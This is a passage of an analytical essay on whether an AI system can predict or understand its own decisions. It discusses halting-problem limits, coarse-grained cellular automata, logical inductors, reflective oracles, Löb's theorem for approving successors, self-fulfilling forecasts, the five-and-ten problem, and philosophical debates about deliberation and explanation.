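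Their second premise extends the limit on prediction from the system itself to everyone else. It depends on the assumption that a safety algorithm has to be simpler than the system it tests, since otherwise the system might be unable to use it. They consider a more complex algorithm that is not itself intelligent, but think its existence is purely speculative. Aaronson's example is a reason to take the possibility more seriously, because Alice can predict Bob by using slightly more computing power to run a copy of him. That may be too demanding or dangerous for a safety test, but it is not impossible in the way their argument requires.

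The most recent of these arguments adds chaos theory. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, considers an agent trying to predict a chaotic environment, where small errors grow exponentially. He gives its prediction horizon, the time after which its errors become too large, as

*T*(ε) = (1/λ) log(δ/*C*ε)

where ε is the error in measuring the starting state, δ is the largest acceptable error, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and *C* is a constant. If λ is 1 per day, measuring ten times more precisely adds only about 2.3 days. Ganguly's main claim is that no consistent reasoning system can compute its own maximum prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments.

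Ganguly only sketches his proof. He relates the problem to the halting problem but doesn't show how to turn an arbitrary program into an environment whose horizon would reveal whether the program halts. He also appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but a system that cannot prove its own consistency may still prove that a particular forecast stays accurate. Even if the claim is correct, it rules out only a general method. For an environment whose constants the agent knows, Ganguly's formula gives an upper limit on the horizon.

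The claim is also about how far ahead an agent can predict its surroundings, not whether it can predict its own output. Ganguly suggests at the end that the result could provide a basis for analysing interpretability, the study of how AI systems produce their outputs, but he gives no argument linking an unknown prediction horizon to a failure to understand the algorithm.

The proofs themselves leave a system free to predict many of its own outputs exactly:

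| Obstacle | What it assumes | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defeating program | The predictor always answers, and the program can run it and do the opposite | A predictor that is right about every program | Correct forecasts by another predictor, or forecasts that the program doesn't use against itself |
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | One method must cover every program, or every input to a system that can run any program | A general test for halting, or for any property of outputs that only some programs have | Proofs about particular programs and inputs |
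| Running time of a single program | The program is already as fast as any program for its task | A routine inside it that always has a well-founded answer much earlier | Shortcuts for wasteful programs, and lucky guesses |
| Time hierarchy theorem | One predictor must cover every program with a given time limit | A predictor that always needs much less time than the limit | Quick forecasts of some programs, and forecasts of any of them by an outsider with slightly more time |

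## What a system can foresee about itself

The proofs against exact self-prediction do not rule out forecasts that cover only some situations, leave out detail or come with a probability. The toy AI that self-destructs under water can make a forecast that covers one situation. Its top-level rule might look like this:

```
def decide(surroundings):
    if under_water(surroundings):
        return SELF_DESTRUCT
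    return complicated_decision(surroundings)
```

A `return` ends the function, so under water the last line never runs and the contents of `complicated_decision` don't matter. The AI only has to prove that the test for water finishes and gives the right answer. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof about a single program.

If `complicated_decision` could edit the rule while the AI was on the beach, the AI would have to examine the function's contents to prove that it never does. The AI's designers could prevent this by keeping the rule in memory that the function cannot write to. An AI that wanted others to rely on its promises would need some safeguard of this kind, because anyone who read the code would have little reason to trust a promise that the AI's later decisions could delete.

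Engineers use similar reasoning on programs with too many states to check one by one. They sort the states into a few groups and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from the starting group to a group that contains a crash, the program cannot crash. Some chains may not match any real run, so the method can raise false alarms. A system that analysed its own code this way could prove that it would not crash without knowing what it would output.

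### Shortcuts that leave out detail

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if finding its state after a million steps requires running it for a million steps or doing an equivalent amount of computation. He argues that such processes are common in nature, and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. If a system's decisions were computationally irreducible, the system could not work them out much before making them.

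Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a process with no shortcut for predicting its details might still have one for predicting its large-scale behaviour. They experimented on *elementary cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

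*Coarse-graining* a rule means finding a less detailed description of it that can run on its own. The procedure divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and picks a summary *P*, which replaces each block with a single symbol. It then runs the original rule for *N* steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks and records what the middle block becomes. The summary works if the middle block's new symbol depends only on the three old symbols. If two sets of blocks with the same symbols produce different new symbols for the middle block, the summary has discarded information needed to determine the new symbol, and the procedure tries another summary or block size.

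When a summary works, the symbols follow a rule of their own. In the equation below, *A* is the original rule, *B* is the new one, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are neighbouring blocks:

*P*(*A*ᴺ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) = *B*(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂), *P*(*x*₃))

Running the original rule for *N* steps and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step.

Rule 146 is a good example, because it produces patterns that look random and may be computationally irreducible, although Israeli and Goldenfeld had no proof that it is. They used blocks of three cells and a summary that turns 111 into 1 and every other block into 0. The symbols then follow rule 128, which is very simple:

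| A cell with its two neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows why this works. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. If the first of the three came from 100, the second would have to come from 001, and the third from 010 or 011, which both give 0. If the first came from 001, the second would come from 010 or 011 and so would be 0. By the same reasoning, five 1s come only from seven, and seven only from nine. So the middle block is 111 after three steps exactly when all three blocks were 111 at the start, as rule 128 requires.

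Solid runs of 1s therefore lose a cell at each end at every step, and no new run of three or more ever forms. If the longest run in the starting row has 1,000 cells, no three neighbouring cells will all be 1 from step 500 onward. Anyone can know this without running a single step, even if there is no quick way to find the value of a particular cell. The missing detail still matters to the original rule, because exchanging one block for another with the same symbol can change cells over an ever wider area, even though the summary stays the same.

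Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions that swap left with right or 0 with 1. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspected that they had failed on these for lack of computing power. The number of ways to label blocks with 0s and 1s grows quickly, from 65,536 for blocks of four cells to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached blocks of seven on a laptop by dropping each partly built coarse-graining as soon as it became inconsistent. They still found no coarse-graining for the same 16 rules, and nobody has shown whether a larger block would work. A shortcut may thus take little computation to use but a great deal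 to find, which would also be a problem for a system looking for one in its own code.

The figure of 240 also makes coarse-graining look a little more successful than it is, because some of the coarse-grainings keep almost no information. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, since it can carry out any computation. Under this rule, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. A summary that turns 01010 into 1 and every other block of five cells into 0 therefore consists entirely of 0s once the rule has run. Israeli and Goldenfeld count this as a predictable aspect of rule 110, "however trivial". They also found summaries that merge blocks whose differences soon disappear, but those summaries remain as complex as the original.

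They make a more substantial forecast with a new automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so the automaton as a whole is irreducible but its digits are easy to predict. The example is contrived because the letters and digits never affect each other. Still, plenty of software has a part that behaves simply regardless of what the rest does, and a system that can read its own code may be able to find that part.

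### A sentence about its own probability

A system can also answer the detailed question with only a probability. Standard probability theory doesn't help much here, because it assumes that reasoners already know everything that follows from what they know. Under that assumption, someone who had read the factoring program would have to give the answer 83 a probability of 1 before doing any division.

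*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that does not make this assumption. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including ones about the outputs of programs and about its own probabilities, and revises them every day while a slower process proves theorems. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so at a probability of 0.3 anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

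The sentence "On day *n*, the probability of this sentence is below one half" has a new version each day. If the price that day is 20 cents, the sentence is true, and a buyer gains 80 cents per share. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a seller gains 90 cents per share. If the price kept landing well above or well below 50 cents, some trader could profit repeatedly. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 50 cents as the days pass.

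Each day's sentence is still either true or false. It is true if the price is 49.9999 cents and false if the price is exactly 50. But once the algorithm has learned the pattern, the price is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be below 50. The proof requires the amount a trader buys or sells to change continuously with the price. Without that restriction, a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, and would make money every day whatever the price was.

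The contrary program defeats its predictor because the predictor has to answer 0 or 1. A logical inductor can answer "about one half", which is never far wrong as a probability but does not show whether today's sentence is true. It does better with most other questions about itself. For example, it learns to tell whether its current probability for a given sentence is between two limits, except when that probability is very close to one of them.

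It also learns about programs that it has no time to run. Given an efficiently generated list of programs that all stop, it learns by day *n* to give the *n*th program a high probability of stopping, even if that program runs for far longer. If the programs on a list never stop but nobody can prove it, the algorithm never becomes certain that they run forever, but it learns to give a very low probability to their stopping within any computable number of steps. This doesn't conflict with Turing's theorem, because the guarantee concerns long lists of programs and allows mistakes about any one of them.

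Nobody could use the algorithm in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account of logical uncertainty as "ultimately impractical". On day *n* the algorithm combines the first *n* traders from an endless list and looks for prices at which the combination makes almost no money. Its running time depends on details that they leave open, such as the order of the traders, but they prove that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a day by which a logical inductor will be confident of it. With such a function, anyone could find out whether a sentence was provable by waiting until that day and checking its probability.

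### An oracle that tosses a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by letting the predictor answer some questions at random. In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. Their oracle takes a program *M* and a number *p*, and answers whether *M* returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. *M* may toss coins and ask the same oracle questions, including questions about itself. The oracle must answer 1 (yes) if the probability is above *p* and 0 (no) if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, both answers count as correct and the oracle may choose between them at random.

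Now let *M* ask whether its own probability of returning 1 is above one half, and then return the opposite of the answer:

*M* = 1 − *O*(*M*, 0.5)

Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability *q*, so that *M* returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* were less than one half, *M* would return 1 more than half the time. The oracle would then always have to answer 1, so *q* would be 1. If *q* were greater than one half, the oracle would always have to answer 0, so *q* would be 0. The only consistent value is one half, because *M* then returns 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer at random.

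The oracle must make a fresh random choice for every question. If it always repeated its first answer, *M* would be certain to return the opposite, making the answer wrong. With fresh choices, *M* can learn the probability of each of its outputs to any precision by asking about other thresholds, since the answer is always yes at 0.49 and always no at 0.51. It cannot learn which output it will give this time, because that depends on a random choice the oracle has not yet made. If such choices count as inputs, *M* has predicted everything about its output that does not depend on an unknown input. The logical inductor's probability of one half is different, because it reflects uncertainty about something that the algorithm and the date already determine.

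Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists. The theorem guarantees a consistent set of answers to all possible questions but does not supply a program for finding them. For a finite set of questions, with a limit on how often the programs consult the oracle, they show how to find the answers by solving a game. The general case requires much more computation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, and shows that all its results are *limit-computable*. A program can produce approximations that converge on the right values, but a real system has to stop the program at some point, and in general it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

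### Approving a successor

A system may also need to make forecasts about a program that does not exist yet, such as an improved version of itself. If the new version is more capable, the old one probably can't foresee its particular actions. Similarly, a programmer who writes a chess program that plays better than she does can't predict its moves, but she may have good reason to expect it to win. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a successor from general facts about how it chooses, without knowing what it will choose. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that authors could not write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than themselves.

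Suppose a system acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor with the same policy and axioms. If whatever the successor can prove is true, then everything it does will be safe, including things nobody has thought of yet, because it will do only what it can prove safe. But the system has to prove that the successor's proofs are reliable, and because the two share the same axioms, it would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

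Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like this can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Write □P for "the system can prove P", and suppose the system can prove that □P implies P. Gödel's methods supply a sentence L that is equivalent to "if □L, then P". The system can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose □L. Then there is a proof of "if □L, then P".
2. The system can check its own proofs, so there is also a proof of □L. Together these give a proof of P, so □L implies □P.
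3. Since □P implies P, it follows that □L implies P. But this is what L states, so the system has proved L.
4. Having proved L, it can prove □L, and P follows.

If P is "this action is safe", the system can prove that a proof of P would be reliable only if it can already prove P. It would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions itself, which the general argument was supposed to make unnecessary. It might prove that weaker axioms are reliable, as in Alexander's ordered families of machines, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

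People disagree about how much this matters in practice. A system could choose successors that are easy to analyse and demand a separate proof for every change, much as engineers verify ordinary software. This seems workable for a specific piece of code, such as a loop that ends when a counter reaches zero, but it is harder to see how it would work for a successor that will design further successors by methods nobody has invented yet. People trust their own future reasoning without proof that it is sound, but such trust may not be enough for a system about to make a billion changes to itself.

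Logical inductors have a weaker form of self-trust that Löb's theorem does not rule out. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, roughly, that a logical inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability for that sentence being above 0.9, is at least about 0.9. This holds without the inductor having worked out the reasoning that will lead to the later probability. Vingean reflection needs this kind of trust, but the result is approximate and concerns beliefs. Logical inductors make no decisions, so the result does not settle when a system should approve a successor.

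A system limited by Löb's theorem may still understand its successor. It may know exactly how the successor searches for proofs and turns them into actions, even though it lacks a proof that their shared axioms never lead to a false conclusion about safety.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A system can sometimes make an accurate prediction because the prediction changes what happens. The standard example on LessWrong is the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary forecasting machine from a story by Abram Demski. A later post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes several ways such a machine could make self-fulfilling predictions without recognising itself in its model of the world.

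Suppose the machine publishes a weekly forecast of what percentage of a sound bank's customers will withdraw their savings. If the forecast is 10 per cent or less, 5 per cent of them do. If it is higher, customers panic and 90 per cent do. Only forecasts of 5 or 90 per cent will come true. These are *fixed points*, forecasts that lead to the outcome they describe.

The machine could reach a fixed point through repeated use. It forecasts that 20 per cent of people will withdraw their money, 90 per cent do, and the next week it forecasts 90 per cent and is right. It could also get there in a single forecast if its model of the world includes a box whose predictions always come true. It considers a scenario in which the box predicts 20 per cent, works out that 90 per cent would then withdraw, and changes the box's prediction to 90 to keep the scenario consistent. It doesn't need to identify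 the box with itself to do this. A machine that simulates itself simulating itself could also reach a fixed point. If it underestimates its own computing power, a simulation several levels down may crash first, and each level above then moves the forecast one step closer to a fixed point.

The post's main remedy is to ask what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. For the bank, the answer might be 5 per cent. The operators could then ask what would happen if they took a particular action. This seems sensible, but a machine that learns from its mistakes would have few chances to check such answers, because people tend not to ignore forecasts they ask for.

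Accuracy of this kind is poor evidence of understanding. A machine that only repeated last week's figure would be right every week after the first. It would have no information about the bank's finances or panic, and it could not work out that a forecast of 5 per cent would have been just as accurate and would have allowed the bank to survive. A machine that could work this out would understand much better why customers withdraw their money, even if its published forecasts were no more accurate.

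A system can also predict itself correctly without understanding itself. If a program ends with `return predict(me)`, it outputs whatever the predictor predicts, so the predictor is always right, even if it never reads the code. This is consistent with premise 1, under which prediction is necessary for understanding but need not be sufficient. But a correct self-prediction is little evidence of understanding until someone knows how the system arrived at it. A person who announces an intention and then carries it out also makes their own prediction come true, but they usually had reasons for choosing it.

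## Predicting a choice while making it

People who announce an intention and then carry it out have predicted their own behaviour, though usually not by studying evidence about themselves. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes two ways of coming to believe that you will lose a match. You might notice that your opponent is better and predict a loss, as anyone else could, or you might decide to lose, perhaps to save your strength. Only you can make that decision, and you base it on what you think counts in favour of losing rather than on evidence that you will lose.

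Some philosophers have concluded that nobody can predict a choice while still making it. If they are right, even an agent with a complete self-description cannot know what it will decide while it is still deciding. That ignorance might be a gap in its self-understanding or just part of deciding.

### MacKay's argument

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who also studied the brain, published an argument of this kind in the journal *Mind* in 1960. He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is a machine and that a person's beliefs cannot change unless the brain changes. Suppose a scientist uses a complete description of Ann's brain to predict its state a minute from now, including her choice between tea and coffee. Should Ann believe the prediction?

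If the scientist's calculation assumes that Ann doesn't believe the prediction, believing it would put her brain in a different state from the one calculated, so she would be wrong to believe it. The scientist could instead look for a fixed point, a prediction that will be correct if she believes it. But that prediction will be incorrect if she doesn't believe it, so she makes no mistake by rejecting it. In both cases, there is no complete prediction that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.

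By contrast, anyone who accepts an astronomer's theory and data must accept the predicted date of an eclipse, because the eclipse will happen then whatever people believe. MacKay called Ann's choice *logically indeterminate* because there is no prediction of it that she must accept in this way, and he thought this left her free even in a deterministic world. Unlike Scriven's argument, his doesn't require the chooser to want to defy anyone. MacKay also accepted that an observer who keeps the prediction from Ann can get it right, as with the sealed envelope.

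The main objection is that some predictions stay true when people believe them. Suppose the scientist does the calculation twice, once assuming that Ann believes "Ann will choose tea" and once assuming that she doesn't. Ann detests coffee, so the answer is tea both times. The two calculations give different brain states, but "Ann will choose tea" is correct in both, and if Ann accepts the scientist's theory and data, she would be wrong to reject that prediction. MacKay's argument applies to a complete description of her brain, but it applies to her choice only if believing the prediction would change what she chooses. That may happen when she is nearly indifferent between tea and coffee.

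The argument is also compatible with Ann understanding how she chooses. A general fact about her, such as that she follows habit unless she is in a bad mood, can easily stay true after she learns it.

### Probabilities for one's own options

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn went further and objected even to partial predictions. On their view, someone deciding between red and white wine should not assign any probability to choosing the red. Other people may assign one, and so may the chooser before or after deliberating.

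Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calls an option *admissible* if the principles of rational choice don't rule it out. He also holds that an agent must regard every *available* option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she is certain of excludes it. His main argument goes roughly like this:

1. The principles of rational choice sometimes rule out an available option.
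2. Suppose that a rational agent in such a situation gives probabilities to her options.
3. She must then be certain that she will choose rationally.
4. So she is certain that she will not choose an inadmissible option.
5. An option that she is certain she will not choose is not available to her.
6. So all her available options are admissible, which contradicts the first premise.

Levi supports the third step with a bet. The agent prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she chooses red. She can buy the ticket and then choose red, so she profits at any price below $1, and her fair price is $1. If her fair price is also her probability for choosing red, she is certain she will choose it. Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that she might buy the ticket and still doubt that she would go through with the choice. Levi replied that choosing red is then not fully under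 her control, and his argument is only about options that are.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects several of these steps. His reply to the betting argument is that a ticket's price doesn't measure a probability when owning the ticket changes what people do. He is almost sure he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less sure if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. He also thinks rational people can doubt their own rationality, since they rarely have evidence that rules out a lapse.

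His objection to the fourth step is more useful here. An agent can be certain that she will choose rationally before she has worked out which option is rational. Similarly, someone who has read the factoring program knows that it will return the smallest factor of 8051 but not that this factor is 83. Levi could assume an ideal agent who sees the best option immediately, but such an agent would have no need to deliberate.

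Hájek also questions the fifth step. Being certain that you will pick the red wine doesn't take away your ability to pick the white. Levi uses "available" to mean something closer to "possible as far as the agent knows", but that makes the first premise less convincing. The principles of choice could still be useful after the agent had ruled out every option but one, to confirm that she was right to do so.

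Levi says that an agent could, without contradiction, have probabilities for her own options while deliberating, but that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon". Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision depends only on the results of each act and how much the agent likes them, so how likely she is to choose an act makes no difference. Hájek replies that some decision theories do use these probabilities. In Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, for example, an agent starts with a probability for each option and uses those probabilities to calculate how good each option is. She raises the probabilities of the options that do better than her current undecided state, then repeats the calculation until she settles.

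Whichever theory is right, a person's estimate of how likely they are to choose an option can be informative even if it is useless for making the choice. Hájek imagines someone deciding between jobs at two universities. While they are deliberating, one of the deans raises the salary by $10,000, and it seems natural for the person to think that they are now more likely to take that job. In another example, you use detailed knowledge of an agent's options and habits to estimate what the agent will do, then discover that the agent is you. It would be strange if this discovery forced you to give up the estimate.

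*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a weaker claim, that a free agent's choice can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the choice isn't random. The contrary program shows one way this can happen, when the situation includes a forecast that the agent can read. But this is no reason to think that people choosing wine can't predict their own choices.

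### Five dollars or ten

Knowing its choice in advance can harm an agent that evaluates its options by proof. In the *five and ten problem*, an agent can take either $5 or $10, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It has the full text of a program that describes its world, including its own program.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an agent that looks for proofs of sentences such as "if I take the $10, I get $10". For each action, the agent checks possible amounts in a fixed order and records the first one for which it has a proof. It then takes the action with the highest recorded amount. The agent has an oracle that determines whether a given sentence is provable, so the search always ends.

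In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. Suppose the agent's list for taking the $10 starts with $0, and its list for taking the $5 starts with $5. The agent then goes wrong as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent will not take the $10.
2. Then there is also a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0", because the "if" part is provably false.
3. The agent tries $0 first, so it records $0 for taking the $10. It records $5 for taking the $5, which it can prove from the program for its world.
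4. Since $5 is more than $0, it takes the $5.
5. So if there is a proof that the agent will not take the $10, it does not take it. The agent's own axioms can prove this, because they cover its program and the order of its lists. By Löb's theorem, there must then really be a proof that it will not take the $10.

The agent therefore takes the $5. If its list for taking the $10 had started with $10, it would have taken the $10.

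The agent has made no logical mistake. It doesn't take the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true in the logician's sense. It also has everything it needs to predict its own choice exactly. But it gets the counterfactual wrong, because if it had taken the $10, it would have had $10. People rarely have this problem. Someone certain of taking the $10 can still say the other choice would have given them $5.

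The problem arose in work on *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, which deals with worlds that may contain copies or predictions of the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing it first and describes an agent that accepts proofs from a malicious helper. The helper gives the agent a valid proof that a bad action is best, and the agent makes the conclusion true by acting on it.

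### Doing whatever one proves one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a solution that Vladimir Slepnev used in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before evaluating anything, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev calls this playing "chicken with the universe".

Suppose the agent's axioms prove only truths. Then they cannot prove that the agent will not take the $10, because it would respond to the proof by taking the $10, making the proved statement false. For the same reason, they cannot prove that it will not take the $5. Since "I take the $10" implies "I do not take the $5", and vice versa, the agent cannot prove which choice it will make.

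This also removes the misleading proofs. If the agent could prove both "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get $0", it could prove that it won't take the $10, but it has no proof of that. It can prove only the correct amounts, so it takes the $10. The agent would have to take any action it proved it wouldn't take, but it never finds such a proof.

Anyone who assumes that the axioms prove only truths can follow this reasoning and predict that the agent will take the $10. The agent has the same information about its program but cannot make this prediction, because it cannot prove that its axioms prove only truths. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot even prove that they are consistent.

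Benson-Tilsen shows that the agents he studies can guarantee the best result in every such world only by doing something equivalent. Each list has to start with an amount at least as high as any possible payoff. If the agent could prove that it would not take an action, it would record that amount for the action and so have a reason to take it. He finds the solution unsatisfactory because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". He leaves open whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own program.

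"Sabotaging" may be too harsh a word, because the agent still has its whole program and can work out what each action would lead to. It gives up only predicting its own choice, which allows it to evaluate correctly the options it will not take. Not knowing its choice in advance therefore helps this agent use its self-description well.

This is a feature of one method of evaluating options, though. The agent could instead ask how much *any* program that took the $10 would receive. The answer would be $10 whatever this agent did, so a proof of its own choice would cause no trouble. Benson-Tilsen mentions this approach but sets it aside because he wants to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning. Such an agent has to work out which parts of the world depend on its decision, without having them marked in advance.

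Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 gives taking the $5 a probability of zero, so the usual formula for what would follow from taking the $5 divides zero by zero. A little doubt makes the formula work, but the result may still be unreasonable. Suppose a robot believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may expect turning right to be a disaster because its circuits would be damaged, and so always turn left, even if the road on the right is better.

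### Velleman on intentions as predictions

The American philosopher J. David Velleman takes nearly the opposite approach, arguing that people make choices partly by predicting them. *Practical Reflection* (1989) begins with someone walking up Fifth Avenue in New York who suddenly forgets why. Most people would stop until they remembered. Velleman takes this as a sign that people want to understand what they are doing while they do it. They therefore tend to do what they expect to do and can make sense of, which makes their expectations come true. For Velleman, an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation that someone adopts because they want it to come true.

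His paper "Epistemic Freedom", from the same year, uses this to explain why the future seems open. Suppose Ann likes both drinks and would have whichever one she expected to have. She can then say either "I'll have tea" or "I'll have coffee" and be right. The evidence doesn't commit her to either beforehand, even if her choice is determined and a silent observer knows what it will be. Velleman thinks people mistake this freedom to say either for a gap in the chain of causes. MacKay had noticed the same kind of prediction, which is correct if Ann believes it, but he stressed that she could reject it without error. Velleman adds that she can also accept it, and that this is how she comes to know what she will do.

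If Velleman is right, Ann learns what she will do by deciding, and observing herself beforehand, however closely, would not be a better way to find out. Her ignorance before she decides would therefore not be a failure to understand herself.

Critics object that people can intend to do something without expecting to do it. In Michael Bratman's example, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but knows that he goes on autopilot on his bicycle and may well ride past. Velleman could say that the man has a goal and not a full intention, though most people would say that he intends to stop.

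Rae Langton raises a different worry, that believing you will do something before you have any evidence for it takes a leap of faith. Velleman replies that the belief provides its own evidence, since expectations of this kind usually come true. Hieronymi suggests that no such evidence is necessary, because people are entitled to rely on their own agency until something shows that they can't.

A wish to understand oneself also seems unlikely to explain why people make good choices. A professor who has long put off reviews could easily make sense of putting off another one, but he could also make sense of finally writing it, since he has good reasons to. Either expectation might come true if he adopted it, so he needs some other basis for choosing between them. The agent in the five and ten problem would face the same difficulty if it decided by prediction. Either "I will take the $5" or "I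 will take the $10" would come true if the agent predicted it, so the agent would still have to compare the outcomes.

### Does a decision have to seem open?

The LessWrong commenter who said in 2010 that no AI can predict its decisions in detail also thought that an AI must experience its decisions as undetermined. If an AI were certain in advance that it would keep a promise, keeping the promise would seem to it more like a reflex than a decision.

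Hieronymi points out that a future event can be "open" in two senses. It may be uncertain, or it may depend on what you decide, and either can be true without the other. Suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal, whatever you do. The outcome is uncertain, but you have no decision to make about it. Conversely, you may be certain that you will marry your partner, because you know what you care about and how you will see the matter when the time comes. The wedding still depends on your decision, and it would be absurd to skip deciding because you already know what you will decide.

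Hieronymi describes a case in which your certainty comes from someone else, to answer the objection that you are certain only because you have already decided. Your best friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement completely. But the decision is momentous, and you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. Over the following weeks you come to see them that way, and then you decide. You never had to forget her prediction, and watching it come true would probably make you trust her even more.

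This seems right, and it suggests a better explanation of why the commenter's earlier examples, dying from a crushed brain and self-destructing under water, don't look like decisions. Nobody weighs any options in either case. The certainty of the outcome matters little, since a 30 per cent chance of self-destructing under water would look no more like a decision. If the same AI could prove that its complicated decision function would weigh all the options and send it away from a fire, it would know the result in advance but would still be making a decision.

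The commenter had a stronger case in saying that an AI has to consider several options even if its choice is already determined. A prediction can't replace this deliberation. Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and told you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but to walk intentionally, you still have to decide to. Similarly, your friend's prediction depends on you thinking properly about the adoption. If you took it as a reason to stop thinking, it might well be wrong.

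Whether not knowing what one will choose is a gap in self-understanding depends on what else the person doesn't know. Someone who can't decide between two jobs may know exactly what they want and lack only facts about the jobs. A professor who always expects to finish his reviews on time, and never does, doesn't know something about himself. He could predict better by looking at his record, but he might still not know why he puts the reviews off.

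## Does understanding entail prediction?

Premise 1 rules out understanding something without being able to predict it, which is the reverse of the professor's situation. If the premise is true of algorithms, it is presumably also true of diseases, species and planets, and philosophers of science have argued about those cases since the 1940s.

### Explanations as late predictions

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that came before it. For example, a cannonball's path can be deduced from Newton's laws and the speed and angle at which it leaves the gun. The same deduction explains the path if made after the shot and predicts it if made before. On this view, an explanation is fully adequate only if it "could have served as a basis for predicting" the event. Philosophers call this the *symmetry thesis*.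 Most of them had abandoned it by the late 1960s, as Douglas recounts in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*.

Even if the thesis were true, it would give premise 1 little support, because it doesn't limit how long the deduction may take. To explain why the factoring program returned 83 for 8051, someone could list the program's 82 divisions and show that only the last leaves no remainder. Anyone who had this list beforehand could have predicted 83, but making the list takes as much work as running the program. The thesis therefore requires prediction only in a loose sense, which any system whose runs end can achieve simply by running.

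The thesis is also about explaining single events. The programmer who understands her factoring program does not have a separate explanation ready for each of its outputs, and it isn't obvious that she needs one.

### Syphilis and the sweepstake

Scriven published two counterexamples to the symmetry thesis six years before his argument about contrary choosers. One was paresis, a brain disease that causes dementia and paralysis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and most of them never do. A doctor can explain a man's paresis by his untreated syphilis, but if she had examined him years earlier, her safest prediction would have been that he would not develop it.

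Hempel replied in 1965 that syphilis does not explain the man's paresis, because it is only a necessary condition for paresis. Nobody can win the Irish Sweepstake without a ticket, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won. Hempel did accept inductive explanations, which use statistical laws. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel 1962) distinguishes them from deductive explanations and applies the same distinction to prediction. But Hempel required an inductive explanation to make the event highly probable, and syphilis does not make paresis probable.

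Scriven and Hempel seem to have had different questions in mind. Syphilis explains why a man has paresis when his uninfected brother does not. But Hempel was right that nobody could explain why the man has it when another patient with untreated syphilis does not.

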